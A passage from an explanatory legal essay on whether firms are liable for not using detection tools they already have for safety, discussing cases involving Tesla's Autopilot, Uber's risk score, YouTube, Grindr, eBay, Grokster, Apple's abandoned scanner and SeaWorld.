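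The third safeguard was automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. Before the crash the car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but it neither sounded an alert nor braked. But a car that braked for everything it detected beside the road would stop constantly, and the driver behind might hit it. Detecting the SUV therefore did not prove that Tesla could tell which roadside objects the car was about to hit. Alan Moore, one of the claimants' experts, did not say conclusively that the emergency brake should have activated.

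In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said that Moore and the other expert, Mary Cummings, had named no car from 2019 with all of these features. It added that tests showed none of that year's most advanced cars could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed. The test results are a serious point about braking. The argument about features is weaker, because the claimants did not need to name a car with all of them if the lack of any one made Autopilot defective and caused the crash. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a Cadillac whose hands-free system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver. That is good evidence that the first two safeguards were possible, although the Cadillac was a rival's car with a different system.

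Tesla's best argument was that the safeguards might not have prevented the crash. McGee admitted that he would have seen the junction if he had been looking. Moore conceded that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, and that restricting where Autopilot worked would not have stopped him from accelerating. Cummings answered that the system had made McGee complacent, so dropping a phone did not seem urgent. She also thought that he would "probably" have lost access to Autopilot that day if the car had included the changes from Tesla's later recall. That is plausible given his 23 strikeouts, but she conceded that it would be speculative to say he would have left his phone alone without Autopilot.

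The judge, Beth Bloom, let a jury decide. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, she thought a reasonable jury could find it a defect that drivers could activate Autopilot on roads it was not designed to handle. In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

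The jury accepted enough of the case to find Tesla liable, including on causation. The verdict does not establish that each of the three safeguards was feasible, because the jurors heard them together, along with a claim that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

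Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups in July, stresses that Florida law judges a product by the knowledge of its time and that the three safeguards were not standard in 2019. It also warns that such verdicts will deter innovation. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August.

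### Repairs made after the injury

Some of the most persuasive evidence in these cases dates from after the accident, because jurors naturally see a later safety change as an admission of fault. Boatland started fitting kill switches, Hyundai and Kia made immobilisers standard in late 2021, and Tesla changed Autopilot in a recall.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits the use of evidence that someone took a measure after an injury that would have made the injury less likely. The claimant cannot use this evidence to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The judge may still admit it for another purpose, such as challenging a witness's testimony or proving that a precaution was feasible, if that is disputed.

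The exception gives manufacturers a strong reason not to dispute feasibility. Suppose a manufacturer testifies that nobody could have put a guard on its machine, but it has sold the machine with one since the year after the accident. The claimant may then show the jury the new machine. If the manufacturer instead concedes that a guard was possible and affordable, the judge will normally exclude evidence of the new machine, and the manufacturer can still argue that the guard slowed the work or would not have prevented this injury.

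A maker may find it difficult to argue about a safety device's usefulness without disputing its feasibility. In *Gauthier v. AMF*, a 1986 case about a snow thrower, the maker accepted that safety devices were technically and economically feasible but argued that their drawbacks had outweighed their benefits. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not put feasibility in dispute, so the jury should not have heard about the maker's later improvements. Other courts interpret feasibility more broadly and allow such evidence when a maker calls a device impractical.

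California's state courts follow a different rule in strict liability cases. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man was hurt when his vehicle went into a canyon, and he blamed its aluminium gearbox, which the company later replaced with one of malleable iron. The Supreme Court of California let the jury hear about the change. The state's evidence code barred evidence of later repairs only when it was offered to prove "negligence or culpable conduct", and a strict liability claim requires neither. The court also doubted that a mass producer would leave a dangerous design in place, and invite many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a repair out of one trial. A manufacturer therefore gains much less by conceding feasibility in a California state court than in a federal court, where judges generally apply Rule 407 even to state-law claims.

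Rule 407 applies only to measures taken after the injury. If the chatbot company launched a suicide detector a month after the son's death, a federal judge would probably exclude evidence of it unless the company disputed feasibility. The lyrics scanner was already running when he died, so the company can't use the rule to keep it from the jury. Most federal courts also apply the rule only to the defendant's own repairs, so the family could show what a rival did later, but they would still have to prove that the rival's detector was achievable when their son was using the product.

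## When is it negligent not to use a tool the firm already has?

Jurors in a negligence case judge the firm's conduct, so they may directly consider what it could do, what it knew and why it did not act. Evidence that the firm already had a tool but used it only to make money therefore carries more legal weight than in a strict liability case. How much more depends largely on what it would have cost to use the tool for safety.

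### An empty barge and two broken radios

The usual way of weighing that cost comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, carrying flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside it. Men from a tug adjusted its ropes carelessly, and all six barges drifted away until a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose, and nobody knew it was leaking. The *Anna C* sank, although two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat.

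Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss because the bargee was away. He wrote that the care an owner must take depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand put no numbers into his formula. He reasoned that the danger was high in a busy wartime harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges, but that a bargee must be able to go ashore sometimes. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse.

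Hand reduced the owner's compensation for the sinking but not for the collision. The men on the tug would have ignored any protest from the bargee about the ropes, so his absence did not cause the barges to break loose. But if he had been aboard, he could have called for help once the *Anna C* was leaking. Similarly, a firm that negligently leaves a tool unused is liable only for the harm that the tool would have prevented.

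Fifteen years earlier, in *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932) had dealt with a precaution that most of an industry did not take. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and other masters who heard them had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The masters of the two tugs missed the forecasts because their radios were out of order. The sets were their own, "partly a toy", and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor supervised them.

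Only one company on that coast equipped its tugs with radios. Hand accepted that common practice usually matches reasonable care, but he would not let an industry set its own standard, because a whole industry might be slow to adopt a useful device. A chatbot company therefore can't excuse itself just by showing that its rivals don't scan for suicide risk either. Hand's finding was that the tugs were unseaworthy, a maritime standard, but lawyers cite the case as an authority on negligence.

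The radios are also an unusually good example of a tool that was already available, because the same sets could have received the forecasts if someone had repaired them. There was also separate evidence of their cost and effectiveness. Hand found that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast. A lyrics scanner, by contrast, would need much more than a repair to recognise a suicidal message.

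### Why owning the tool changes the result

Suppose a detection tool costs $20 million to build, or $5 million a year over four years. Running it for safety costs another $5 million a year, including the cost of reviewing its alarms and the cost to customers it wrongly affects. It would prevent $8 million of expected harm a year.

| Each year | Firm without the tool | Firm that built it for revenue |
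|---|---|---|
| Building the tool | $5 million | Already spent |
| Running it for safety | $5 million | $5 million |
| Burden of the precaution | $10 million | $5 million |
| Expected harm averted | $8 million | $8 million |
| Does the formula require it? | No | Yes |

The burden is how much more a firm will spend if it takes the precaution than if it doesn't. The second firm's $20 million is already spent, so it is a sunk cost and not part of the burden. The first firm's burden includes the $20 million it has yet to spend. Over four years, the first firm would pay $40 million to avert $32 million of harm, while the second would pay $20 million to avert the same amount.

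The harm side of the comparison is also a difference, because it counts only the harm that the tool would prevent, not all the harm connected with the product. If customers suffer $100 million of harm a year and the tool would prevent $8 million of it, the first firm still does not have to spend $10 million on the tool.

The second firm's duty to act depends on a margin of only $3 million a year. If adapting the revenue tool for safety costs more than $12 million over the four years, that firm need not act either. Adapting the lyrics scanner could easily cost more than that. The duty also disappears if the adapted tool averts less than $5 million of harm a year.

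The firm's size also matters. Suppose a firm has twice as many customers and no tool. If running costs and harm both double, it would spend $15 million a year, $5 million to build the tool and $10 million to run it, to avert $16 million of harm. It must therefore build the tool even though it has no commercial use for it. So for the largest companies, already owning the tool may matter less than claimants suppose.

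One objection is that this treats the more capable firm more harshly. Both of the original firms expose the public to the same danger, yet only the one that invested in the technology is liable. A customer injured by the other firm may reasonably wonder why that firm's failure to invest should count against the customer.

The usual defence is that both firms face the same test in different circumstances. Making the first firm act would cost $2 million a year more than it saved, while making the second act would save $3 million more than it cost. This is a good defence if negligence law aims to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks that equally dangerous firms should owe their customers equal protection. A claimant might also argue that the first firm's real burden was $5 million too, because it could have earned back the cost of building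 the tool as its competitor did. But a court would probably hesitate to tell a company what business it should have gone into.

The American Law Institute accepts some of this inequality in § 12 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Physical and Emotional Harm*, which treats skills or knowledge beyond most people's as circumstances to consider when judging whether someone acted with reasonable care. A chemist who knows that two solvents react violently together is careless to store them on the same shelf, though a neighbour who doesn't know this might not be.

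How § 12 applies to a tool is less clear, because the section covers skill and knowledge but does not mention equipment. The expertise of a firm's engineers would count, as would anything the firm had learned about its users by running the tool. The tool itself fits more naturally into the Hand formula, where it lowers the burden of taking precautions. Section 12 also does not require a firm with excellent engineers to take every precaution they can devise, because their ability is one of several circumstances to consider.

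### Uber's risk score

More than 3,000 passengers have sued Uber in American courts over sexual assault or misconduct by drivers. Part of their evidence concerns software called Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch, or S-RAD. *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025) traces it to 2016, when Uber's data scientists reported that safety incidents were rare but predictable. An early forecasting model used 43 predictors, such as feedback about a "creepy driver" and the number of bars near the pickup. In a 2018 test in Los Angeles, S-RAD predicted 15% of sexual assaults on Uber's basic service. Uber was using it across the United States by 2022.

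S-RAD gives each pairing of driver and passenger a score from 0 to 1, and Uber tries to choose a low-risk match. Courthouse News reported from the first federal trial that Uber also sets thresholds, which vary by city and time of day, at which it could block a trip.

Uber's tool differs from the lyrics scanner because Uber built it for safety and was already using it that way. The passengers complained that Uber did too little with the scores. An internal document from 2024 acknowledged that the system still dispatched trips it had identified as high-risk. Like the second firm in the example, Uber had already paid to build the tool, so under the Hand formula the dispute should depend on the costs and benefits of doing more with a high score, such as warning the passenger or refusing the match.

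In *Uber's record on safety is clear*, Nilles (2025), Uber's head of safety for the Americas, credits S-RAD with reducing the rate of sexual assault and misconduct reports by 10%, but says it cannot reliably predict what will happen on a particular trip. From 2017 to 2022, Uber received such reports for 400,181 of its 6.3 billion American trips, or roughly one in 16,000. About three quarters of the reports were less serious, by her account, and the most serious kind occurred on about one trip in five million. She adds that blocking every late-night request from a bar would strand people, who might then drive drunk.

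Her point about rare events is a strong argument against blocking. Even if the most serious kind of assault were a hundred times likelier than usual on trips with a high score, it would happen on only one in 50,000 of them. But the Los Angeles result gives only the share of assaults that the tool predicted. The burden also depends on how many harmless trips Uber would have had to block, which the result doesn't include.

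Blocking is also only one option. Hand noted that a barge owner must take more care when a storm threatens, and a risk score can give a similar warning. Uber could reserve an expensive precaution for the trips that most need it, or look for a different driver. Drivers' records could guide these choices, since Uber's scientists found in 2017 that incidents were 12 times more likely when a driver had previous reports of sexual misconduct, according to The New York Times' *Flagged for sexual misconduct, many Uber drivers stay on the road*.

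### What the first federal jury decided

Jaylynn Dean was 19 when she ordered an Uber to her hotel in Tempe, Arizona, in November 2023. She had been drinking, and she said the driver stopped in a dark parking lot and raped her. S-RAD had scored the trip at 0.81 before the pickup, as JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case* reports, and Uber dispatched it without a warning. The score is better understood as a measure of relative risk, though a juror could easily misread it as an 81% chance of an assault. Assaults are so rare that it almost certainly did not mean that.

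An Uber executive testified that warning Dean would have been "impractical", according to The Star's *Uber found liable in rape by driver* (2026). A warning is easy to send, but Dean might not have seen one before the pickup. When Uber noticed that the trip had ended early, it sent her a message asking if she was all right, and she did not see it. Sending another driver would not have depended on her reading a message.

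Judge Charles Breyer had narrowed the case before the trial. *Pretrial Order No. 28* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) dismissed claims by Dean and others that the app was defective because it did not block risky pairings. Breyer compared the matching algorithm to a taxi dispatcher, who performs a service. He reasoned that whether Uber fed the algorithm the right data was a question about Uber's "level of care", which is a matter of negligence rather than product design. He admitted that the distinction was a fine one.

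He let the passengers proceed with a different design claim, that the app should have let riders choose a driver of the same gender. They could again point to an existing use, since Steel reports that in 2019 Uber let women drivers in Saudi Arabia choose women passengers. Uber delayed a similar option in the United States partly because it feared discrimination and other lawsuits, which it estimated could cost more than $100 million. It could not have measured that kind of burden from the Saudi launch.

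The jury in Phoenix gave its verdict on 5 February 2026, deciding three claims separately:

- **Negligence:** Uber was not negligent.
- **Design defect:** Uber's app was not defective.
- **Apparent agency:** Uber was liable, because Dean reasonably believed that the driver worked for it.

The jurors awarded Dean $8.5 million in compensation and no punitive damages. Her lawyers had asked for $144 million in total. The award rests entirely on apparent agency, which Dean did not need S-RAD to prove. Apparent agency is a form of vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for another's wrong even if it was not at fault itself.

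The score was most relevant to the negligence claim, which the jury rejected. But the verdict is weak evidence about how jurors will treat such tools. In Courthouse News' *Uber liable for sexual assault by driver*, one juror said that the driver had shown no obvious red flags when Uber hired him, "So we felt that Uber wasn't negligent". If the other jurors reasoned the same way, they focused on the hiring and may have given little thought to the dispatch. Their finding on design defect did not settle whether Uber should have blocked the match, since Breyer had already dismissed that claim. Uber's lawyers also used S-RAD in its defence, as a sign that the company led its industry in safety.

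Law360's *Dean v. Uber Technologies Incorporated et al* reports that Uber asked Breyer in March 2026 to overturn the verdict, arguing that Arizona law does not allow liability on this basis. By October, passengers had won two federal trials and Uber had settled another case before trial, according to Consumer Notice's *Uber Sexual Assault Lawsuit Reaches Settlement Ahead of Trial* (2026).

### Capability does not create a duty

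The Hand formula helps a court decide how much care a firm should have taken. It applies only if the firm had a legal duty to take care toward the injured person. Without that duty, even obvious carelessness brings no liability. The duty was easy to establish in Hand's case because a drifting barge endangers the ships around it, and people who create a danger generally owe care to those it threatens.

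American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from a danger that somebody else created. A strong swimmer, for example, generally has no duty to save a drowning stranger, even if the rescue would be easy. Likewise, if a payment company's fraud classifier flagged a customer's plan to attack a neighbour, the company could easily call the police, but a neighbour suing for negligence would still have to show that the company owed them a duty.

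Courts make exceptions for certain relationships, including the one between a carrier and its passengers. Insurance Journal's *Judge Rejects Uber Denial of Liability in Student's Death on Freeway* (2021) reports that a California judge ruled that Uber is a common carrier, like a taxi company, and so had to take care of the student until the driver had let them out somewhere relatively safe. California's civil code requires carriers to use "the utmost care and diligence" for their passengers' safety, according to Advocate Magazine's *Liability in TNC (Uber/Lyft) sexual-assault cases*. Uber would have owed that duty even if it had never built S-RAD, so the software matters only to whether Uber took enough care.

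The family suing the chatbot company is in a better position than the neighbour because their son was using the company's product, and they can argue that its replies added to the danger. Separately, an online company may still have statutory immunity for some kinds of content.

A firm can also take on a duty by starting to protect people. The rule appears in § 324A of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, published in 1965. It applies to someone who agrees or begins to provide a service to another, and who should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third person. If the provider is careless and the third person suffers physical harm, the provider may be liable in any of three situations:

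- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The provider had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the third person.
- The harm occurred because the other party or the third person relied on the service.

A companion rule, § 323, covers services a firm provides directly to the injured person and requires either increased risk or reliance.

Scanning for lyrics would not normally count as an undertaking to protect users, because the company does it to protect itself. Selling schools a monitor for suicidal messages would come much closer, especially if a school had stopped making its own checks. Uber's S-RAD falls somewhere between the two. Uber did use it to protect passengers, but a passenger who had never heard of the score could hardly have relied on it, and so would have to show that Uber's carelessness made the ride more dangerous. Families suing OpenAI also rely on undertakings,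 and a safety system the company already runs is more useful evidence of a duty than a tool it uses only for business.

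## Why have courts sometimes refused to draw the inference?

By 2007 YouTube had software that could search its site for copies of a copyright owner's videos, but it ran these searches only for its business partners. The English Premier League, which was not a partner, argued that YouTube should lose its legal protection because of this selective use. Few claimants have had better evidence of feasibility, since the software was already searching the same website for the same kind of copying. The judges rejected the argument, although they did not doubt that the software worked.

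In most of the strongest decisions for defendants, the court accepts or assumes that the firm could have built the safeguard, then decides the case on another ground, such as a statute or a rule about what the firm had to know.

### YouTube's tool for partners

The statute in YouTube's case, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, gives companies that store their users' material a "safe harbor" from copyright damages if they remove infringing material once they know of it or receive a proper notice. A company can also lose protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the "right and ability to control". But under § 512(m), protection cannot depend on whether the company monitors its service.

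Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube in March 2007, and the Premier League sued that May. The two suits covered about 79,000 clips. Judge Cabranes wrote the Second Circuit's 2012 opinion in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.*

The act requires companies to have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. The Premier League and the other claimants said that YouTube had undermined its policy by setting up its search tools to miss their videos. Cabranes replied that a company may refuse to search for infringement, or to share its search tools, unless the tool is a "standard technical measure", which roughly means one that copyright owners and online companies have developed together by broad consensus. Nobody had argued that YouTube's own software qualified, so YouTube could choose who was allowed to use it.

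The claimants also argued that YouTube controlled the infringement because it could block any clip. Cabranes pointed out that a company must remove infringing clips to keep the act's protection, so if being able to remove them also disqualified it, no company could stay protected. He held that control requires "something more" than the ability to block clips, but didn't fully define it. In 2025 the Second Circuit upheld the safe harbour for another video site in *Capitol Records v. Vimeo*, again finding too little control.

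Viacom alleged in its original complaint that YouTube withheld its copyright tools to push owners into granting licences. That may well have been YouTube's commercial incentive, but § 512(m) makes no exception for companies with a selfish reason not to search.

The copyright owners did better when they used YouTube's business activity to prove knowledge. In February 2007 Patrick Walker, who ran video partnerships, asked colleagues how often people searched for terms such as "soccer" and "Premier League" so that he could prepare a bid for rights to Premier League matches. He also asked them to take down "clearly infringing, official broadcast footage" of leading clubs before a meeting with sports executives. Cabranes thought a jury could infer from messages like the takedown request that YouTube knew about particular infringing clips, and he sent the case back. Staff estimates that 75–80%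 of streams contained copyrighted material were not enough on their own, because they did not identify any clip for YouTube to remove. The Southern District of New York (2013) ruled for YouTube again, and Viacom settled the following year.

This reasoning does not extend far beyond copyright. Congress left most of the searching to copyright owners, who at least know which works are theirs. The safe harbour also covers only copyright claims, so it would not protect the chatbot company from a suit over the son's death.

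### Grindr and the missing block

Online companies facing injury claims usually rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. So a website generally isn't liable for a user's defamatory comment, even though a newspaper can be liable for printing a reader's defamatory letter. When the complaint is about a missing safeguard, the parties mostly dispute whether the claim treats the company as a publisher.

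Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on Grindr, a dating app, and sent strangers to find him in person. Herrick went to the police 14 times and asked Grindr for help about 50 times, according to the court papers quoted in MediaPost's *Grindr Prevails in Battle Over Online Harassment*. He sued in 2017, arguing among other things that the app was defective because it could not keep an abuser out.

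Herrick's evidence of feasibility came from other companies. The Southern District of New York's *Herrick v. Grindr* lists his allegations that similar apps could remove offensive content within 24 hours and were better at stopping blocked users from opening new accounts, and that Grindr did not use "proven and common image recognition" tools. Grindr's own commercial technology helped him less. The app's main attraction is showing users who is nearby, but Herrick's lawyer agreed that Grindr did not know where Herrick was, because he did not have the app on his phone. The strangers learned his location from his former boyfriend's messages.

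Judge Valerie Caproni dismissed the claims in January 2018, and the Second Circuit affirmed in *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019). In the central passage, which the law professor Eric Goldman quotes in *Important Section 230 Ruling from the Second Circuit*, the court reasoned that the missing features mattered to Herrick's injury only because they would have made the fake profiles harder to post or easier to remove. His design claim was therefore a complaint that Grindr had failed to "combat or remove" someone else's content. The courts never asked whether image recognition would have stopped the former boyfriend, because Section 230 barred the claim even if everything Herrick alleged was true.

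Herrick replied that he was suing over the app's design, which was Grindr's own work. He had a point, because many safety features work by stopping people from doing something, which on a messaging app usually means sending messages or posting. On the court's reasoning, such an app could lack almost any of these features without being legally defective. The ruling was a summary order, which does not bind the Second Circuit in later cases. In *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019), the Supreme Court merely declined to hear his appeal.

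Other courts have since been more receptive to design claims. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two young men killed in a speeding car blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let them sue because Snap had made the filter and could have removed it without changing anyone's messages. In 2025 the same court let claimants argue that Twitter had made abuse images too hard to report.

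Claimants against social media firms have built on this distinction. A study of seventy of their complaints calls the approach a "doctrinal pathway around" Section 230, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Burke on Section 230 and Design Defects* (2026). A Minnesota judge let the state sue over how TikTok's features "are designed to facilitate known harm", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026). In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Judge Nguyen, 2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's early appeals over Section 230 because it did not yet have jurisdiction to hear them.

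These rulings are less useful to a claimant who argues that a firm should have used a classifier. Snap could delete its filter, and Twitter could improve its reporting form, without reading anyone's posts. A classifier has to read posts to score them, so a claim that a firm should have scanned its users' content looks more like Herrick's claim than the one against Snap. The family in the chatbot case may avoid this problem because the company's own product generated the replies, though the law on that is unsettled.

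### What eBay knew and what Grokster intended

Even when no statute protects the defendant, a claimant may have to prove something about the defendant's state of mind that no tool can establish. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (Second Circuit, 2010), the jeweller complained that eBay was letting sellers auction counterfeit Tiffany silver. eBay earned fees from these sales and promoted Tiffany goods to its users. It also had software called a "fraud engine" that searched listings for signs of fraud, and it removed the listings that Tiffany reported.

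Tiffany argued that eBay knew many of the pieces were fake and should have acted without waiting for a report. The court held that general knowledge was not enough, and that eBay would be liable for its sellers' trademark infringement only if it kept serving sellers when it knew, or had reason to know, that particular listings were infringing.

This case did involve some doubt about feasibility. Software could find listings that contained the word "replica", but eBay never handled the jewellery and could not tell from an ordinary-looking listing whether a bracelet was genuine. That limitation made eBay's conduct look more reasonable, but the rule about knowledge did not depend on it. Even if eBay had owned a perfect counterfeit detector, it would not have known which listings were fake if it had never used the detector.

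One objection is that such a rule rewards a company for not looking for infringement, and the court partly accepted it. Cabranes later quoted its warning that a service with reason to suspect infringement may not avoid learning of particular transactions "by looking the other way". Lawyers call this wilful blindness, which means being aware that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. The court found that eBay had not done this. But a firm that switched off a working detector just as it began to flag a particular seller would face much greater legal risk than a firm that had never built one.

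Both sides can cite the Supreme Court's decision in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and another company, StreamCast, gave away file-sharing software and earned money from advertising. Most of the sharing infringed copyright. An earlier case about Sony's video recorders had protected companies that sell a product with substantial lawful uses, even if they know some buyers will misuse it. In footnote 12 of *Grokster*, the court added that the seller of such a product cannot be held liable merely for failing to prevent infringement, because such liability would come too close to undoing the protection in the Sony case.

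The footnote applies only when there is no other evidence of intent, and in *Grokster* there was plenty. Both defendants had courted former users of Napster, a file-swapping service notorious for infringement, and their advertising income grew as people used the software more. The court agreed with the film studios and record companies that the failure to develop filtering tools underscored the defendants' intent to promote infringement. StreamCast had turned down another company's offer to help monitor infringement, but it was willing to protect its business by blocking the internet addresses of those it suspected of monitoring its network.

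In *Grokster*, the court did not need to decide how well a filter would have worked, because it was asking why neither company had tried to make one. This makes the case an awkward precedent for an injured claimant, who must prove that the safeguard would have helped but need not prove intent. The decision is more relevant to punitive damages, which often depend on the firm's motives.

### Apple's abandoned scanner

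In the cases so far, the courts had little reason to ask whether the safeguard itself might be harmful. In August 2021 Apple announced NeuralHash, a tool for finding images of child sexual abuse. It would turn each photo on an iPhone into a short code, called a hash, and compare it with the hashes of known abuse images before the photo reached iCloud, Apple's online storage. Apple planned to review an account only after about 30 matches, and estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

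Apple delayed NeuralHash within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022. The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit* attributes the delay to warnings from researchers and others that Apple could extend the scanning to other material. A phone that can search for abuse images can also search for banned political cartoons if a government adds them to the list. When Yahoo objected to filtering, the main problem was the filter's mistakes. Even a scanner that made no mistakes could be extended to other material, and its accuracy might make it more attractive to a government that wanted to do so.

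Two groups of claimants sued Apple for not scanning. The first complaint, *Doe v. Apple Inc*, filed in August 2024, involved a child who had received abuse videos and sent others back. Judge Noël Wise dismissed that case in 2025. MLex's *Apple wins dismissal of US 'privacy-washing' litigation over CSAM* (2025) quotes her finding that the claimants had not alleged, and apparently could not allege, that Apple knew of those particular videos. Scanning would also have had limited effect, because matching hashes finds only images that are already on a list. It might have caught the videos the child received but not new ones the child had made.

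The second suit fit the technology better. Two survivors, known as Amy and Jessica, said that images of their abuse were still circulating on iCloud years later. They sought to represent 2,680 people and estimated the compensation at up to $32.8 billion, according to the journalist Jones. They also wanted a court order making Apple change iCloud. They argued that the lack of a scanner was a design defect because Apple could safely add "readily available" features.

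Wise dismissed that suit for good on 13 July 2026. She accepted that Apple could have scanned for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as its competitors did with a rival tool called PhotoDNA. But she reasoned that "a tool that detects CSAM must review CSAM", so Section 230 applied, as it had in *Herrick*. Apple's general awareness of the problem did not change that. She distinguished the Twitter case because Twitter could repair its reporting system without monitoring anyone's content.

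The judge in the Apple case was plainly unhappy with the result. She wrote that the law allows companies to scan for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) but does not require it, and she urged lawmakers to change that. Goldman (2026), in *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, thinks she gave too little attention to the drawbacks of scanning. He considers encryption the main reason for Apple's decision not to scan, but her order mentions it only twice. He argues that forcing Apple to scan private files would give governments and other bad actors a dangerous new way to attack users. He expects the case to go to the Ninth Circuit, where he says "anything could happen".

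The claimants reply that privacy was an excuse. In a January 2026 filing, described in Law360's *Amy et al v. Apple Inc*, they called Apple's concerns pretextual, and the earlier complaint blamed "a Business Choice" rather than encryption. Their argument is strongest for ordinary iCloud accounts, because Apple holds the keys to those photos and could check them on its own servers, as its competitors check theirs. It is weaker for customers who have turned on end-to-end encryption, which Apple began offering for iCloud photos in December 2022, because Apple cannot see their photos. Scanning those would mean searching the customer's own phone, as NeuralHash was meant to do. A court deciding whether iCloud would have remained a useful product with scanning might reasonably give different answers for the two kinds of account. Wise did not have to decide that question because Section 230 ended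 the case first.

West Virginia may get further with the suit its attorney general, John McCuskey, filed against Apple in state court on 19 February 2026. It alleges that "specific design choices" enabled crimes involving child sex abuse material (Bloomberg Government, *West Virginia Sues Apple Over Child Sex Abuse Material*, 2026). The complaint quotes Apple's head of fraud, who in 2020 called iCloud "the greatest platform for distributing child porn" (JURIST, *West Virginia attorney general sues Apple over encryption, child pornography*, 2026). The remark is powerful evidence that Apple knew of the problem, but it is not evidence that a safer design was feasible.

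So far the courts have ruled only on whether the case belongs in state or federal court. Apple moved it to federal court, arguing that it acts under a federal officer when it reports abuse images as federal law requires. A federal judge rejected that argument and sent the case back to state court, and Apple has filed a notice of appeal. Section 230 applies in state courts too, but West Virginia's judges do not have to follow Wise's reading of it.

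If courts reach the design claim against Apple, they will have to decide how much its competitors' scanning proves. The West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials* says that Apple made 267 reports of such material in 2023, against 1.47 million from Google and more than 30.6 million from Meta. These figures are good evidence that large companies can afford to scan, but much weaker evidence of how many abuse images iCloud holds. A company that doesn't scan finds little to report, and Meta's users share far more with one another than people do through a photo backup.

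Apple's privacy argument may also persuade a state court less than it persuades Goldman. After Meta stopped offering end-to-end encryption on Instagram, a New Mexico court ordered it not to bring the feature back for five years, as Crowell & Moring's *The Next Saga in the End to End Encryption Debate* explains.

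## How do regulators and newer statutes treat a capability already in use?

A regulator usually has to prove that a safeguard would reduce a danger, not that it would have saved a particular person. This is easier to prove when the company already uses the safeguard elsewhere in its business. SeaWorld, the marine park operator, lost such a case over its killer whales.

### SeaWorld's barriers

Dawn Brancheau, a trainer at SeaWorld's park in Orlando, Florida, drowned on 24 February 2010 when a killer whale called Tilikum seized her during a show and pulled her into the pool. She had been lying on her back on a platform a few inches under water, and the whale was supposed to copy her by rolling over.

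The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, had no specific rule about killer whales. It relied on the general duty clause, a 1970 provision for dangers that no specific rule covers. Under the clause, according to the D.C. Circuit's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014), the government must prove that:

- An activity or condition at the workplace presented a hazard to an employee.
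- The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
- The hazard caused death or serious physical harm, or was likely to.
- A feasible way existed to eliminate the hazard or "materially reduce" it.

A precaution is feasible under this clause if it is "economically and technologically capable of being done". OSHA therefore had to show that protecting the trainers was possible and affordable. It also had to show that the precaution would make the work much less dangerous, but not that it would have saved Brancheau.

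An administrative law judge ruled for OSHA. SeaWorld appealed to the D.C. Circuit, disputing that it had recognised the hazard and that OSHA's precautions were feasible. Its handling of Tilikum weakened its case on both points.

SeaWorld had treated Tilikum as especially dangerous long before Brancheau died. The whale had killed a trainer at a Canadian park in 1991. SeaWorld barred trainers from swimming with it, let only experienced trainers work with it and kept visitors at a distance. Judge Rogers, who wrote the majority opinion, took these rules as evidence that SeaWorld recognised the hazard, but they were poor evidence that a safer show was feasible, because trainers still worked within the whale's reach.

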